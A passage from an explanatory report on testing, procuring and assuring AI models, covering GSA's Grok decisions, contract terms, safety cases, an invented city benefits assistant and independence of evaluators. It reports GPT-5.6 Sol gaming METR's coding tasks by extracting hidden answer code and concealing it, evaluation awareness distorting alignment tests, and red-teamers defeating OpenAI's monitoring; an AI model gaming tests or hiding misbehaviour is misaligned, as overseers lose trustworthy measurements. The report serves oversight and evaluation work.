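The first row shows what the model does by default. This matters to an agency whose programmers will call the model directly, perhaps before anyone has written instructions for it. It also allows a fair comparison between vendors, because neither model gets help from a well-written prompt. But a cloud host's filters may be active, so the tester has to record where the model was running.

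The second row is closest to what employees would use, and on this evidence alone the two models are equally safe. The gap between the first two rows shows how much of that safety comes from the prompt. Nearly all of Model A's safety does, so one person could undo it by deleting a paragraph of the prompt.

The third row shows the estimated damage from a bad edit to the prompt, whether malicious or careless. Some increase is normal because operators need models that follow their instructions, so a buyer should compare the figure with other models' rather than expect zero. Model A might still suit an agency that controls the prompt and limits who can change it, but Model B would be the better choice if the vendor can change the prompt without asking the agency.

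One prompt per condition isn't enough, and the hostile set should include edits that look reasonable. A reviewer might have approved the July 2025 instruction to "not shy away" as a call for frankness, since it didn't order Grok to praise Hitler. Where the model is tested also matters, because GSA reaches models through commercial cloud services, while the July failure happened on X, with xAI's own prompt and software. GSA's team tried to reproduce the failure, but the official didn't tell FedScoop whether they succeeded.

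### Approving a whole family of models

GSA approves "model families" that pass its tests. Whitman said the agency would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to a safety board. The September agreement then included Grok 4 Fast, which the unnamed official did not list among the models tested. GSA may have tested it anyway or treated it as part of the family.

Family approval is practical because developers release new versions every few months, and agencies would always be using old models if each one needed a full review. But versions with similar names can behave very differently, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did in the biology tests. xAI has since released Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.7, and a buyer who relied on a 2025 approval of "Grok 4" would know little about any of them. If each new version had a 10% chance of a serious new fault, the chance that at least one of six versions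 had such a fault would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

Approving a whole model family protects even less against changes to the system prompt, because those changes leave the model's name and version the same. A sensible compromise is to approve a family provisionally, run a short fixed test on each new version and each new system prompt, and do a full review if the results change by more than a set amount. GSA told FedScoop that it was "continuously monitoring" and running safety benchmarks, which may amount to this, but it hasn't said what result would lead it to withdraw an approval.

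### Whether the decisions fit together

An agency can reasonably accept a model for one job and reject it for another, so it is not necessarily contradictory for one part of the government to warn about Grok while another clears it for classified work. The September agreement only made Grok available at a set price, and an agency that bought it still had to authorise its own system. USAi is for experiments by employees across the government, whose requests nobody can predict. The Pentagon's suggested uses for Grok on GenAI.mil include market research and supply-chain management (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The Journal's sources also said that officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games. A willingness to say what other models refuse to say could be useful for that job.

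The phrase "in unguarded configurations" is compatible with this reading because it does not cover how Grok behaves once an agency adds safeguards. Those safeguards could make Grok safer or less safe.

This explanation is incomplete, because GSA runs USAi and could have put safeguards around Grok there. If those safeguards would have made Grok safe enough, safety was a poor reason to leave it out. Otherwise, the Pentagon and the designers of America.gov needed to know why the safeguards would have been inadequate. Restricting a system to vetted staff mainly prevents deliberate misuse. An analyst with a security clearance can still receive a false summary, and the consequences could be worse on a classified network than in a sandbox.

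Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because GSA has not published the versions it tested, the prompts, the failure rates or the pass mark. They also can't see how Claude, Gemini and Llama did on the same tests. If those models also complied readily without a system prompt, the internal report would be a reason to guard all of them rather than single out Grok. GAO's covert test later found Grok and three of its rivals vulnerable. GSA has good reason to keep its prompts secret, but publishing the failure rates for each condition would reveal little.

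### The purchasing rules that applied

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos to federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists the requirements and recommendations in M-25-22. An official must authorise each system before deployment, and the contract must cover matters such as privacy and the use of government data. The memo encourages agencies to test products before awarding a contract and throughout the contract. If they run an independent evaluation, the test data should resemble real use and stay hidden from the vendor.

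The rules are stricter for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to Branch, the memos require agencies to test the AI before deployment, monitor it continuously, and stop using it this way if they can't reduce the risks. An assistant that drafts emails could fall outside this category. Both memos exempt national security systems, so they are a poor basis for Branch's criticism of the classified agreement.

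A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", added a requirement that language models bought by agencies be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the contract templates that the Pentagon issued in October 2026 to carry out the order. In 2025, more than 30 advocacy groups had argued that Grok failed the order's standard. The order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" ideological judgments, so xAI could answer that the July posts were an accident, but this would not show that Grok met the separate requirement of truthfulness.

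These rules let each agency decide what test result is good enough. In April 2026, GAO published a review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including GSA and the Pentagon, and found that agencies struggle with this decision. Officials at all the agencies it interviewed had trouble choosing test methods, and those at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined universal tests don't yet exist. GAO's sample was too small to represent the whole government, but two of its cases are directly relevant to Grok.

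Disaster-relief officials used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, but then found they couldn't require the vendor to test the product after the award. An existing agreement like the 42-cent offer could create the same problem. GAO also notes that the Pentagon's July 2025 awards used "other transaction agreements", which mostly fall outside the normal purchasing regulations. These agreements are faster and more flexible, but GAO had earlier found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

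None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool meant to detect suicidal thoughts and kept no record of the lessons, although it was buying other tools for suicide prevention. GAO recommended that each agency collect such lessons and share them through a repository run by GSA, and all four agreed. If they do this, an agency considering Grok could learn why another had decided against it.

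In March 2026 GSA also made an agreement with CAISI, the government's AI testing body. According to GSA's announcement, CAISI will supply tools and advice for evaluating models on USAi, help interpret benchmarks, and support tests in real federal work. The two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. This should improve the tests, but the announcement doesn't commit either body to publishing results or give CAISI the power to block a purchase.

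### Five terms for the contract

GSA's standard contract clause for AI took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to. It overrides conflicting vendor terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause covers some of what the Grok case shows a buyer needs, and the retailer could adapt it.

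The contract should first name the configuration the buyer tested, including the model version, the host, the system prompt and the filters. "Grok 4" or "the latest model" is not specific enough. If the vendor wants to keep its system prompt confidential, it can give the buyer a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the prompt changes.

GSA's clause gives the vendor seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less guarded or less truthful, which could be too slow. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within about five days, and it might not have considered the change reportable. A buyer is safer with advance notice of every change to the named configuration except urgent security fixes, whether or not the vendor thinks the change matters.

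Notice of a new version is of little use unless the buyer can retest. GSA's clause lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and safety. The contract should also require the vendor to keep the old version running until the buyer has finished retesting, and should override any ban on benchmarking.

The fourth term should require the vendor to hand over its full test results for the named configuration. The same applies between agencies. GSA began charging for USAi in September 2026, and one of its officials now promotes the platform by saying that GSA handles the testing, so agencies can "just rapidly turn the key", according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). An agency that accepts this offer depends on GSA's tests much as the retailer depends on its vendor's, and should ask to see the results.

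Finally, the buyer needs the right to suspend use. GSA's clause allows this at any time, whereas the June 2026 draft allowed it only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. The broader right lets an agency act on the day of a failure, but officials could also use it to pressure a vendor politically. Civil liberties groups see a similar danger in the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. A buyer can reduce the risk of misuse by specifying in advance which test results or incidents will trigger a suspension, and who decides.

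The retailer also has to be able to use this right in practice. If its whole customer service runs on one assistant, suspending it on a Saturday leaves customers without help, and the manager on duty may hesitate to do it. Having an older version that has already passed the tests, or a few staff on call, would make that decision much easier.

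## From test results to an assurance argument: safety cases

A good contract gives the buyer test results and the right to act on them, but someone still has to decide whether the results show that the product is safe. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision in writing. It starts with one claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check against evidence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and industries including carmaking and healthcare have since adopted it.

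The main practical benefit of a safety case is that it shows where evidence is missing. The retailer could have a thick file of refusal rates, red-team reports and monitoring statistics but no evidence on whether staff notice false refunds.

### The claims in a worked example

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards include refusal training, filters, identity checks, account bans and daily updates against newly discovered jailbreaks.

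The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a class of risk above a threshold T, which could be a number of expected deaths per year. It depends on three others:

- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known route. The evidence is experts' reading of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities.
- Along that route, the risk stays below T if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures.
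- The safeguards do stay in place. The evidence is the developer's own commitments, plus a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them.

The claim about the known route needs the most support. The developer has to show that its estimate of the risk errs on the high side, that the estimate is below T, and that it would correct a growing risk within a month. The first of these requires test requests like those a real novice would make, safeguards no stronger than those in use, and a model that behaves the same way in the test as in deployment. It also requires red teamers who are more skilled than novices and strongly motivated to succeed. The developer therefore hires them for their skill, pays them well for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company, since shareholders gain if the product is released.

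If any of these turns out to be false, a reader can follow the structure upwards and see which conclusions fall with it.

### How attackers' effort becomes a risk estimate

Each red teamer tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they have obtained after each hour of work. Constant bans would interrupt the test, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the delay a ban would cause, which a separate team measures, to their total time. The result is E(r), the extra time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

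The expert-hours measurements in earlier sections stop about here. Clymer and colleagues go on to ask whether the extra time would make people give up. If a novice makes Q requests a day without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards the novice makes the same progress, but later:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p(t) is the chance of success after t days. The yearly risk is then

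risk = a × D × (average of p(t) over the time that people spend)

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a success. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist with no assistant at all, and the remainder is the "uplift".

Suppose that ten people a year make an attempt, of whom eight stop after 30 days and two after 90. Suppose also that every day of useful work with the assistant costs two more days of evading safeguards, and that an unguarded assistant gives a 0.2% chance of success after ten days. With some more made-up chances, the model gives:

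| | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.018 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 0.280 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 0.036 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.018 successes a year, compared with 0.262 for the unguarded one. If the threshold is 0.02, the developer can release the guarded assistant. But if 20 people a year make an attempt, it adds 0.036, and the developer can't release it even though the red-team result is the same.

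Of the model's seven inputs, only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards, and even that includes some judgement because testers can't legally try every way around a ban. Experts estimate how long people persist, the damage, the chance of success without AI, and the number of attempts, which nobody can measure. They also use capability tests to help estimate Q and the chance of success with an unguarded assistant. For several claims in the case, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment".

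Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is still generally more helpful than no model. That seems right if the developer also reports the values at which its conclusion changes. In the made-up example, the conclusion changes at just over 11 attempts a year, a specific figure that outside experts can dispute.

### When the developer has to act

The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release. Its red team can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them, as a real attacker could. If the forecast risk is about to exceed T, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

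Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month period arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which every safeguard suddenly failed. The risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that need only a few requests, such as disclosing a customer's address.

The case follows five steps from the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are together sufficient. Stating the requirement before testing makes it harder to fit the target to the results, such as by setting a 5% limit after measuring a 4% failure rate. The list should include the safeguards that keep the others working, as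 a failure at Anthropic shows.

### A real argument and its correction

In February 2026 Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which assesses how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and its safeguards. In August it had to correct the report's conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. The lapse affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

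Anthropic had a model search the contractors' messages for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

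The attack trials of Anthropic's filters could not have revealed this, because the filters were switched on during the trials. The claim that failed was that the safeguards in use were at least as strong as those tested. The February report did not cover the feedback platforms, so to find the gap, a reviewer would have had to ask for a list of every route people used to reach the models. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction, since few outsiders could have found the fault.

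### A city's benefits assistant

The following example is invented. A city wants an assistant on its website to answer questions in English and Somali about housing, food and disability benefits. It would explain who can apply, what the deadlines are and which documents are needed, and would show logged-in residents the status of their own claims. It could not decide, change or submit a claim. Its users would be residents and the relatives who help them, many of them short of money, ill or afraid of losing their homes. The city expects 20,000 conversations a month.

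Caseworkers and residents' groups agree on four harms and a tolerable rate for each before anyone runs a test. They apply the limit on wrong advice separately to each language, which makes five claims:

| Claim | Test | Sample | Result | Remaining doubt | Retest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of English answers misstate a rule or deadline | Caseworkers grade answers to questions from last year's phone calls | 1,500 | 6 wrong (0.4%) | People may type different questions from those they ask by phone | New benefit rules, model or documents |
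| At most 1% of Somali answers do | Somali-speaking caseworkers grade answers to similar questions | 500 | 19 wrong (3.8%) | The cause could be the model's Somali or its search for documents | A repair, tested on fresh questions |
| At most 1 conversation in 100,000 reveals another resident's record | Staff hold ordinary conversations as dummy residents, some with the same name | 3,000 | None | The true rate could be 100 times the limit | A change to the login or record lookup |
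| At most 2% of people in an emergency get no human contact | Social workers read simulated conversations of up to 30 messages | 400 | 3 missed (0.75%) | Real people may hint where simulated ones speak plainly | A new model or system prompt, or one real miss |
| At most 3% of honest questions meet a refusal | Caseworkers ask awkward questions, such as how to declare cash earnings | 600 | 12 refused (2%) | The sample is too small | A new model, filter or system prompt |

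The claim about English answers passes. By the 95% standard used throughout, six errors in 1,500 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.8%, which is under the limit.

The claim about Somali answers fails. The true rate is about 2.5% even on the most favourable reading at that standard, so more testing would only confirm the problem.

The city can't yet tell whether the claim about other people's records is true. After 3,000 clean conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 20 disclosures a month. Lowering that bound to the limit would take about 300,000 clean conversations, or 15 months of traffic. The city would do better to replace the claim with one it can check. If the software gives the model only the record of the person who has logged in, engineers can inspect that code and attack it directly, and the model's behavior matters much less. Some risk remains,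 for example when a family shares a login.

The claim about emergencies passes narrowly, with an upper bound of 1.9%. The claim about refusals is undecided, with an upper bound of 3.2%, but another 600 questions would lower that bound to 2.8% if the share of refusals stayed the same.

If those questions go well, the city can defend a smaller top claim than it wanted, that this configuration is safe enough to answer questions in English, without access to records, as long as the city keeps its phone line. Somali speakers would then have to phone during office hours, while English speakers could get answers at midnight. The city should count this as a disadvantage of its decision and put more Somali-speaking staff on the phones until it has fixed the assistant.

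The case also needs conditions for withdrawal. Each week, caseworkers grade a random sample of 300 answers, and the city suspends the assistant if eight or more are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, this would happen in only about one week out of 80. The city would also suspend the assistant if it mishandled a single serious emergency.

### Who should gather the evidence

The vendor should test first, because it can fix the problems it finds and has access nobody else does. But the city's caseworkers know the rules, so they should write the questions and grade the answers. An outside firm should attack the login and record lookup, under a contract that rewards it for serious findings and lets it report them to the city without the vendor's approval. Someone who did not choose the product, perhaps the city's auditor, should then decide whether the evidence supports the claims.

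Under the AI Security Institute's guidance, third parties can gather evidence themselves or assess the developer's evidence. Either job can go wrong if the developer controls what the third party sees or publishes.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

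METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review was only to protect confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. METR considers such reviews reasonable. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

The main measurement also failed. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, is how long a coding task takes a human when the model completes it half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

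| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left several of the longest tasks with no data, and METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on long-term trends and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That judgement may well be right, but METR, an outside evaluator, was relying partly on the company's own evidence.

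METR also found the model's cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and disclosed them. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide it. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they mean that counting bad behaviour can't show whether the claim is true. METR says that would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which a test before release doesn't provide.

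### How independent the evaluators are

By September 2026, companies and officials were arguing over who should test frontier models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the main outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had left to join METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to the work.

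Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. METR says AI developers have given it access and tokens, which means free use of their models. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might get less of both next time. Access can already be poor. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and run out of time before release.

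In November the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members share people and grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risks. A METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Funders who fear a catastrophe could influence which dangers get tested, and might leave out problems such as wrong advice about housing benefit, though they seem to give evaluators little reason to play down danger. Evaluators who share funders and staff may also share blind spots, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected evaluators.

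Outside evaluators can get better terms. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks four companies for allowing more access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits will check compliance, though, so an auditor could find that a company had followed all its procedures even if the procedures were weak.

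### Arguments written to persuade

People who write a safety case usually want to release the product, so they may choose evidence that favors release. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company can always write a "self-convincing safety case" if the release matters enough to it. Feakins and colleagues worry that most AI safety cases are written after the model is finished and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers instead justify an engine by the decisions they made throughout its design, with testing as one part of the argument. Safety engineers call a document that only confirms an earlier decision "paper safety".

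A developer can partly answer this objection by starting the case early, naming the tests and limits in advance, reporting every run, and asking a separate team to look for flaws in the argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with one internal review and another by METR.

METR (2026) reviewed a later report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak, suspected that evaluation awareness had distorted the alignment tests, and noted minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. Outside reviewers can check a developer's claims more thoroughly if they are allowed to attack its systems as well as read its reports. METR also describes an exercise in which one of its employees and one from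 Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

Numbers can make a weak argument look exact. Each bound in the city's table has a 5% chance of being too low, so if the five bounds are independent, there is about a 23% chance that at least one is too low. The usual remedy is to choose cautious values, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution leads to "crying wolf" and burdens developers unnecessarily. The city could instead run larger samples for the two or three claims its decision depends on and acknowledge that the others are rough.

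No test result supports the claim that experts have thought of every route to harm. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for how they affect people's reasoning, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. A list of claims can discourage people from looking beyond it, but without one, nobody would know which assumption a surprise had disproved. Feakins and colleagues reply that in established industries, the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

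Finally, safeguards can fail together. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and reviewers catch 90% of the rest, so 1% get through. If a single setting turns off both safeguards for 1% of traffic, about 2% get through, half of them because of a fault that testing each safeguard separately would not reveal. Anthropic's safeguards failed this way when one internal flag disabled both the blocking and the logging. OpenAI describes the layers around GPT-5.6 as "more than the sum of its parts". To support such a claim, a tester has to attack the layers together and look for any account, setting or model that several of them rely on.

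### Releasing in stages

Some failures will be unknown at release, but a developer can limit how many people they affect. OpenAI says it starts with conservative safeguards and adjusts them as it learns from real use. A developer can also give different users different versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

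The city could begin with 50 caseworkers, who would check each answer before passing it on. After a month it could open the assistant to 5% of its website visitors, or about 1,000 conversations a month, and later to everyone who writes in English. The city should set separate limits for each stage beforehand, because otherwise the pressure to finish the project will determine when the next stage starts.

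An early stage without reported problems is evidence of safety, but only for failures that somebody would have noticed. METR said it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A resident who misses a deadline may not find out until a claim fails, so the city's caseworkers would have to follow up with some early users.
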